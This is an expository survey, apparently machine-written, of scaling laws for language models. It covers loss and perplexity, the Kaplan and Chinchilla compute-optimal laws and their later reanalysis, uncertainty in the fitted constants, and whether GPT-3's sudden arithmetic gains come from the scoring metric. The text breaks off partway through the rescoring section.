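# Scaling laws for language models and the effect of benchmark choice

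## What scaling laws predict and what benchmarks measure

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on, and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to small models and use it to predict the performance of large ones that nobody has trained yet. The best-known laws concern a model's error in predicting text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that this error falls along regular curves, some of which hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

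Most people who use a language model care about whether it can solve a maths problem or write a working program, rather than about its prediction error. Developers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Benchmark scores often change less regularly with scale than prediction error does, and researchers disagree about why and about how much can be learned from the scores.

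### Tokens and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

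The loss measures how well this has worked. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over a large body of text that they kept out of the training. Its full name is cross-entropy loss and its unit is the nat. Suppose a text continues with two tokens:

- The model gave the first a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.
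- The model gave the second a probability of 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30.

The average is 1.50 nats per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example, perplexity is about 4.5, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 4.5 equally likely tokens.

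Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Other comparisons use bits per byte, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Researchers add up the loss over the whole text, divide by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, and then divide by the text's length in bytes. If the two tokens above took up nine bytes, the result would be 0.48 bits per byte.

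### Parameters, data and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model processes in training (counting repeats), and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters.

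The same compute can therefore produce very different models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared two in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. So a claim such as "performance grows with compute" depends on an assumption about how the developer divides the compute between N and D.

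### The shape of the curve

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the general form of a loss law:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is N, D or C, and the other three symbols are constants to fit. L∞ is the irreducible loss, a floor that the curve approaches and never passes. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as x grows; the exponent α sets how fast. An invented example with a floor of 2.00 shows the pattern:

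| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss minus floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²¹ | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 10²² | 2.64 | 0.64 |
| 10²³ | 2.51 | 0.51 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor, L − L∞, by a fifth. Equal ratios become equal distances on logarithmic axes, so the values in the last column fall on a straight line. Its equation is log(L − L∞) = α log x₀ − α log x, and its slope is −α. The total loss, L, falls by 6.7%, then 5.7%, then 4.8%, so on the same axes it follows a curve that levels off.

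There is a floor because text is never fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of" several words are reasonable, and no amount of training will settle which one the writer chose. Henighan and colleagues interpret the irreducible loss as the entropy of the text, its built-in unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). At the time they could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language. The laws of Kaplan and colleagues have no floor at all, although they remark that the curve must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a law with a floor and two reducible terms:

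L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest achievable loss, the second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data.

The floor is a fitted constant and is not observed directly. A curve with a floor and one without can predict similar losses for small models but diverge for larger ones, where forecasters need them. Models can also keep improving in other respects when their loss is close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues trained image models, adapted them to classify pictures, and found that classification kept improving with model size after the loss on generating images had nearly levelled off.

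### Benchmarks and metrics

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, define a benchmark as a set of problems, each with a way of grading a solution, together with a protocol for getting solutions out of a model. The protocol fixes the wording of the prompt and the method of sampling an answer. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, is a typical case. In the setup of *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing ways of cutting text into tokens, the prompt contains eight worked examples, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each of 1,319 problems, and a program checks whether the answer matches the reference.

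A model's benchmark score depends heavily on the evaluation protocol. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten on average, its expected score with a single attempt is 10%. If it gets ten independent attempts and the problem counts as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers call these measures pass@1 and pass@10.

The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Exact match is a strict version for written answers that gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so 418 in place of 428 gets no credit. A continuous metric changes gradually with the model's probabilities. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures performance on multiple-choice questions in three ways: the loss on the benchmark's questions, the probability of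 the correct choice, and accuracy. The following figures, again invented, show how three models of increasing size might do on one question with four options, where the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
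| Probability of the other two, together | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 2.41 |
| Right answer's share among the four | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the small model to the medium one, the right answer becomes three times as likely, but accuracy stays at zero. The next increase in likelihood is smaller, yet accuracy goes from zero to 100%. A benchmark's accuracy doesn't necessarily jump like this, because it is an average over many questions. It rises gradually if the questions start to be answered correctly at different model sizes, and sharply if most of them do so at about the same size.

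Truong and colleagues note that accuracy can jump with scale, while the probability of the correct choice often improves more predictably. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced each benchmark's usual metric with the bits per byte of the correct answer, which reduced the error of scaling-law predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73.3% of the benchmarks. But a continuous metric doesn't measure the output a user receives, and the medium model in the table still gives the wrong answer even though its loss has improved.

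### Pretraining and post-training

The discussion of loss so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is poor at following instructions. Developers then put it through post-training, which includes further training on example conversations and solutions, reinforcement learning from people's judgements of its answers, and, for mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

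A pretraining scaling law relates loss to model size (N), training data (D) and compute (C), but a released model's benchmark score also depends on its post-training and on how much computation it may use to reason before it answers. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore get very different scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

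### Four claims

Arguments about whether AI progress is predictable often run together four claims:

1. Loss follows a curve that researchers can extrapolate to larger models.
2. Benchmark scores follow such a curve too.
3. Sudden gains in benchmark scores come from the metric.
4. The rising scores of released models reflect ability beyond the tests.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

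A scaling law for loss is meant to predict the loss of models that were not used to fit it. A formula with several free constants can fit its own data closely and still miss the next model, so *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) argues that a good loss law must accurately predict the loss of runs with more compute than those used to fit it. Developers depend on such predictions because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they can usually afford to train a very large model only once, and they have to choose its size and amount of data beforehand. A reliable loss law would let an outside forecaster predict at least one quantity, the loss, from planned spending on compute.

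Extrapolating benchmark scores also requires assuming that a given loss corresponds to a given score. A common method predicts loss from compute, then converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve that is flat near the level of guessing, rises, and flattens again near the top. The conversion may fail even if the loss law holds. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some tasks on which scores improve steadily with scale, others on which they level off, and others on which they get worse, all while the overall loss may fall smoothly. Small models also often score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, regard the laws for pretraining loss as well established but see little consensus on how to approach laws for downstream tasks, the tasks on which people test a trained model.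 Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that a law that worked would help developers choose data and methods for the abilities they want, and help safety teams estimate the scale at which models acquire dangerous ones.

The claim about metrics is an explanation for apparent leaps in ability. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the trend in the smaller ones did not predict it. If the leap comes from strict scoring, a safety team that switches to a continuous metric can watch the ability grow in models too small to be dangerous. If it does not, a developer could cross a dangerous threshold in a single training run without warning. Lourie and colleagues cite work on both sides: a change of metric removes some leaps, and others persist. Even if strict scoring explained every leap, that would not show that benchmark scores are predictable, because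 a curve that looks smooth once all the models exist may still have been hard to extend from the first few. The strict metric is also sometimes the one that matters, since a program that is nearly correct may not run.

Even without a scaling law, one can ask whether released models' rising scores reflect ability beyond the tests. A score can rise because the model has become more capable, because the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data (known as contamination), or because the developer prepared the model for that style of test. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, and lists contamination, outdated tests and narrow sets of tasks among its causes. Anyone who forecasts by extending the trend in published scores needs to know what those scores measure. The problem is more immediate for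 governments, which risk making ineffective or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence and leaving people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Developers already face the same problem with their own models, and the report notes that several released new ones with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

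## The loss laws of 2020 and 2022 and their re-analysis

Most later work on how a language model's loss depends on scale builds on Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022), the second of which is known as the Chinchilla study. Both studies found smooth curves, but they led to conflicting recommendations for how developers should use their compute. Other researchers have since explained most of the conflict, corrected an error in the Chinchilla fit, and shown that the fitted constants are much less certain than the curves suggest.

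### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their parameter counts left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. When they counted parameters this way, models of different depths fell on a single curve.

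They fitted one law for each resource, for the case where the other resources don't hold the model back:

| Scarce resource | Law | Change in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | −16% |
| Data (tokens) | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | −20% |
| Compute (FLOP) | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | −11% |

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, and halving it with parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

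The compute law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that this size grows as C^0.73, while the amount of training data grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

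They also calculated where their laws would have to fail. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. At some point, then, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They put that point at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Within two years, developers were training models near that point, including Gopher and Chinchilla.

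### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training tokens.

In the first method, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too few tokens, so loss is lowest at a size in between, which they took as the best size. In the third, they fitted their law with a floor, L = E + A/N^α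 + B/D^β, to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best size from it.

The best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute should be used to train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens.

The gap between the model sizes predicted by exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 grows with the compute budget. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a best size of 4.68 billion parameters from the 2020 law and 2.86 billion from their own. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Gopher's budget, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, is 576 times larger. Extrapolating from those two calculated sizes to Gopher's budget gives about 480 billion parameters with an exponent of 0.73 and about 69 billion with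 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the second prediction with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla's better results are strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence about the exact optimum, because the two models were the only comparable runs they had at large scale.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two laws to how the 2020 study set the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run (the warm-up) and lower it over the rest (the decay). The 2020 study used one schedule, long enough for about 131 billion tokens, for nearly all its models. Partway through such a run, the learning rate has not yet come down, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run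 planned to stop there. Using these mid-run losses makes training on little data look worse than it is.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, then corrected the method one step at a time. The analysis used over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent of the best model size after each step.

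| Method | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured a raw exponent of 0.88 and then adjusted it for having used one batch size throughout. (The batch size is the number of tokens that the model processes between two adjustments of its parameters.)

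The last layer of a transformer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the curve. The warm-up had a similar effect. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, so the smallest models had to train past their optimal total number of tokens just to finish it. The optimal amount of data therefore looked too large at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased, which made it seem that most extra compute should go to larger models.

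Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but doing so moved the exponent by only 0.03. The experiment in the final row reached their result without any decay. Their exponent was the better one, but Porian and colleagues showed that their explanation of the difference was mostly wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results by algebra. Embeddings make up a smaller share of a model's parameters as the model grows. In the relation they fitted to the Chinchilla models, a model with 100,000 non-embedding parameters has about 22 times as many embedding parameters. The two counts are equal at 10 million, and at 1 billion the embeddings add only 5%. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small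 as those of 2020, then left out the embeddings and refitted how the best model size grows with compute. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. As a check, they trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

The same approach also explains why the loss exponents differ. In the 2020 study, the loss falls as C^−0.057 at a fixed batch size, while in the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.155 or faster. Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to their artificial data and got an exponent of about −0.07. Interpreting an exponent therefore requires knowing what the researchers counted and whether their formula includes a floor.

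The two explanations overlap but differ on tuning. Pearce and Song saw only small effects from most changes to the training schedule, while tuning and warm-up together account for about half of the shift that Porian and colleagues measured. Porian and colleagues used far more training runs and larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law, even for models of 4 million parameters. This need not contradict the earlier work, because they were asking whether a law fits the losses, and a law can fit well under different ways of counting while its exponents differ.

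### Fitting the formula

The third Chinchilla method has become the standard way to fit a scaling law. It works as follows:

1. For every training run, record the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the final loss L.
2. Choose starting values for the five constants E, A, B, α and β, and calculate the loss that the formula gives for each run.
3. Take the difference between the logarithms of the calculated and the observed loss, and turn it into a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to 0.001 and in a straight line beyond that, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit.
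4. Change the constants little by little in the direction that lowers the total penalty, until it stops falling.
5. Repeat from 4,500 different starting points and keep the constants with the lowest penalty, since a single search can get stuck in a poor solution.

Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹², and the formula gives:

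- a loss from finite size of 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.339 = 0.085
- a loss from finite data of 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.285 = 0.142
- a total of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92 nats per token.

The floor accounts for 88% of the total. Only the remaining 0.23 nats can respond to more parameters or data.

The formula also gives the best division of compute between model size and training tokens. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best size, the larger model lowers the loss by as much as the missing tokens raise it, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). With the constants above, a is 0.46.

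### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this fit using a scatter plot from the Chinchilla paper. Each point's position showed the model size and compute of one run, and its colour showed the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five with very little data and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240 with the same penalty.

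| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent of the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Calculated loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Calculated loss of Gopher | 1.97 | 2.00 |

B is now five times as large, and its standard error is more than half its value. A higher B and a higher β largely offset each other over the range of the data, so runs of this kind can't determine either one precisely.

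Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, and this narrow range was the first thing that looked wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about fifty times as wide, and estimated that a range only 0.001 wide would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original study had probably used fewer than 500.

One of the original study's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program met its stopping criterion too early. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers had repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, but each of those fits also stopped close to where it began. The constants therefore hardly varied between resamples and looked precise. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper added a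 further error, raising the data term for Chinchilla by about 15%.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, have since extracted the data points from the same figure with a program that decodes the drawing instructions in the file, and reproduced the correction to the interval. Their check makes an error in copying the points unlikely, but it does not test the training runs, since both groups depend on the same ones.

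The correction strengthened the main finding of the Chinchilla study. With the original constants, the study's third method gave an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. With the revised constants, the third method also gives about 20. The predicted loss is lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher with either set of constants.

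### From an error in loss to an error in compute

The two fits' predictions of Chinchilla's loss differ by only 0.05 nats, less than 3%. But they differ far more when used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss, as forecasters often do. For a loss of 1.80, the original constants give about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 120 times Chinchilla's training compute. Under the revised constants, no amount of compute would be enough, because the lowest possible loss is 1.817. The data cannot settle whether 1.80 is reachable, since the standard error of that minimum is 0.03.

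Small errors grow in this way because only the loss above the floor responds to compute, and only slowly. On the revised constants, it falls as C^−0.178 when the developer divides compute in the best way. Reducing it by a factor k therefore takes k^5.6 times as much compute, since 1/0.178 is 5.6. Chinchilla's calculated loss is 0.157 above the floor. If a forecast of that loss is 0.01 too high, the true distance from the floor is 0.147, and the forecaster would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of (0.157/0.147)^5.6, or 1.4. The table repeats the calculation for larger errors and for a budget 100 times as large, where the loss is only 0.069 above the floor.

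| Error in loss (nats) | Error in compute at Chinchilla's budget | Error in compute at 100 times that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.02 | 2.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 0.05 | 8.6 times | about 1,400 times |

Errors of this size are normal. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the losses of two runs can differ by about 0.02 nats when only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, is changed. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute in five published sets of language models, then predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most. The typical error was about 2% of the loss on the original Chinchilla data and nearly 10% on the worst set. An error of 2.3% on a loss of 1.97 is 0.045 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about seven in compute.

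Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how far apart two fits can be if both match the data. They used four real scaling ladders, each a series of increasingly large models trained with one recipe. One ladder was the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and another came from Meta's Llama 3 models. For each ladder, they fitted the constants with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants with an equal or lower penalty. They extrapolated all these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the ladder. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

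Some of this spread arises because the fitting procedure had missed the lowest possible penalty by between 2% and 180%, and a better search removes that part. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a method that divides all the possible constants into regions and discards a region only after proving that it contains no good fit. On an artificial ladder, they found two curves that differed by a factor of 75 in compute, even though both had penalties within 1% of the minimum. More careful fitting doesn't remove this ambiguity, but more data over a wider range of sizes might.

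These factors are extremes, taken from the two most different curves that the data allow, and they do not measure how probable either curve is. A forecaster with good reason to think that α is close to 0.35 could rule some of the curves out. But researchers usually publish a single curve, which hides the range of curves that fit equally well and may imply very different budgets.

### Tuning small models

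All these fits take the losses of the small models as given, but each loss depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and a poor choice makes a model look worse than others of its size. To measure how much this matters, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one of 268 million. They repeated the fit after trying 4, 16, 64 and 256 combinations of settings at each scale.

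No law was visible with 4 combinations, and the results were still too noisy to estimate one with 16. A law appeared clearly at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. Other improvements made less difference to whether a law appeared, but some made it much more precise. For example, letting the learning rate decay reduced the squared error on the test model by 98%.

Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four combinations drawn at random have about a 28% chance of including one this close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Even that one can miss the best loss by up to 0.1 bits per character, which is about 0.3 nats per token in ordinary English text and many times the errors in the table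 above.

Poor tuning can also bias a scaling law that is still visible in the data. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss a lot for small models and only a little for large ones. Without that tuning, small models perform too poorly relative to large ones, so the fitted curve is too steep and overestimates the gains from additional scale.

Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws existed in their experiments even for models under about 100 million parameters, although laws based on such small models are commonly considered unreliable. They argued that earlier researchers had searched too little to see them. Because extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, they recommend small experiments mainly for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs works better as models grow, rather than for precise forecasts.

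### A law and its constants

The evidence that loss follows a regular curve is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of constants. The results that would count against a regular curve are also different from those that would count against a particular set of constants.

The 2020 and 2022 results conflicted because of differences in counting and tuning, and the curves agreed once researchers corrected for these. None of the re-analyses found that carefully tuned large models regularly missed every curve that fits the smaller ones, by more than differences in random seed can explain. Such a result would cast doubt on the existence of a law. For example, the losses might stop falling well above the expected floor, or drop suddenly at some size.

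The exact formula is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend where the formula predicts a straight line, and got different slopes from the lowest-, middle- and highest-compute thirds of their data. They took this as a sign that the best models for large compute budgets may be even smaller than they had calculated. Zhao and Ren (2026) give a possible reason in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*. They show mathematically that if a model learns some kinds of text faster than others, the best division of compute changes gradually with the budget, so no single exponent is right at every scale.

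Bryant and Liu point to cases where the formula fails. It predicts a loss of more than 400 nats for a model with a single parameter, although guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives only 10.4. It also can't describe how a large model can get worse at predicting new text when it is trained on a small text many times. Their version adds a term for this effect and an upper limit on the loss, and it predicted the runs that used the most compute better than the original did on all five sets of language models.

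This flexibility makes it harder to test whether a law exists. If researchers may add a term whenever the data depart from the fitted curve, they can fit some law to almost any smooth set of losses afterwards. Predicting the result of a much larger run in advance, as in the forecasts for the Delphi and MAI-Base-2 models, is a stricter test.

A claim about the constants is easier to refute. The range of 0.454 to 0.455 failed the first time someone refitted the data. The advice to put most new compute into model size failed two tests, because a smaller model beat a larger one at 10²¹ FLOP and Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher. The advice to grow parameters and data roughly equally has held up better, but it would be in doubt if well-tuned experiments on similar text kept finding an exponent far from 0.5. The values that Zhao and Ren collect from later work on filtered text run from 0.52 to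 0.58, and Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.53 on computer code. These differences may well be real, because Bryant and Liu stress that the constants describe one kind of model, one collection of text and one training recipe. A developer who changes the recipe has to fit them again.

A rough value for the exponent is enough to divide a compute budget sensibly between model size and data, because loss changes little near the best model size. With the revised constants, a model twice the best size for Chinchilla's budget has a loss only about 0.005 nats higher, which a fifth more compute would make up. Kaplan and colleagues had found much the same with their own law. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss has no such margin for error, and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if the curve behind it fits every model trained so far.

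## GPT-3 arithmetic and the argument that sudden gains come from the metric

The standard example of a sudden gain in ability is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of eight language models that OpenAI presented in 2020. The smaller models could hardly add two three-digit numbers, but the largest usually could. Researchers still disagree about whether the models changed abruptly or only their scores did, according to a 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues.

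### The jump

The usual definition of an emergent ability, one that larger models have and smaller models lack, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

Their first example comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. The arithmetic task consists of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, and the prompt contains two solved examples. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, could add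 four- and five-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition alone as 1% for the model just below 13 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring partly explained the jumps, since exact match can hide steady improvement on long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as the small models grew, even while the scores stayed close to guessing. They still thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. The falling loss also didn't help them predict at what scale a score would jump.

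### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a formula. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (c/N)^α.
2. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. So p = exp(−(c/N)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1.
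3. Exact match requires every token of the answer to be right. If the errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is right with probability p × p × … × p = p^L. (L stands here for the length of the answer, not for the loss.)
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

The table works this out for an answer of five tokens.

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Probability that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
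|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its accuracy stays so low that it looks flat on a chart from 0 to 100%. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 59%. The effect is stronger for longer answers. Accuracy equals p when the answer is a single token, but with 20 tokens a p of 0.9 gives only 12%.

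Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.2 the model gets 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of the answers right, or one in 3,125, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test 97% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. A third cause is that the comparison includes too few large models, which leaves very few points on the steep part of the curve.

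A smooth loss law produces a leap in accuracy, however, only if the loss on the answer's tokens falls quickly. In the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to web text, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by 16%. That would raise p from 0.5 to 0.56 and five-token accuracy from 3% to about 5%. GPT-3 improved at addition much faster. Under the formula, −ln(accuracy) equals L times the loss, so the ratio between two models' losses can be calculated from their accuracies, whatever the length of the answer. A rise from 8% to 80% means that the loss fell by a factor of 11 while the number of parameters grew by a factor of 13. The exponent is therefore about 0.9, compared with 0.076 for web text. An exponent this large is plausible because a sum has only one right answer and the loss can fall to zero, but no one could have derived it from the general loss law.

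### Scoring GPT-3's answers again

If the explanation is right, the jump should disappear when researchers score the same answers less strictly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, again with two solved examples in the prompt.

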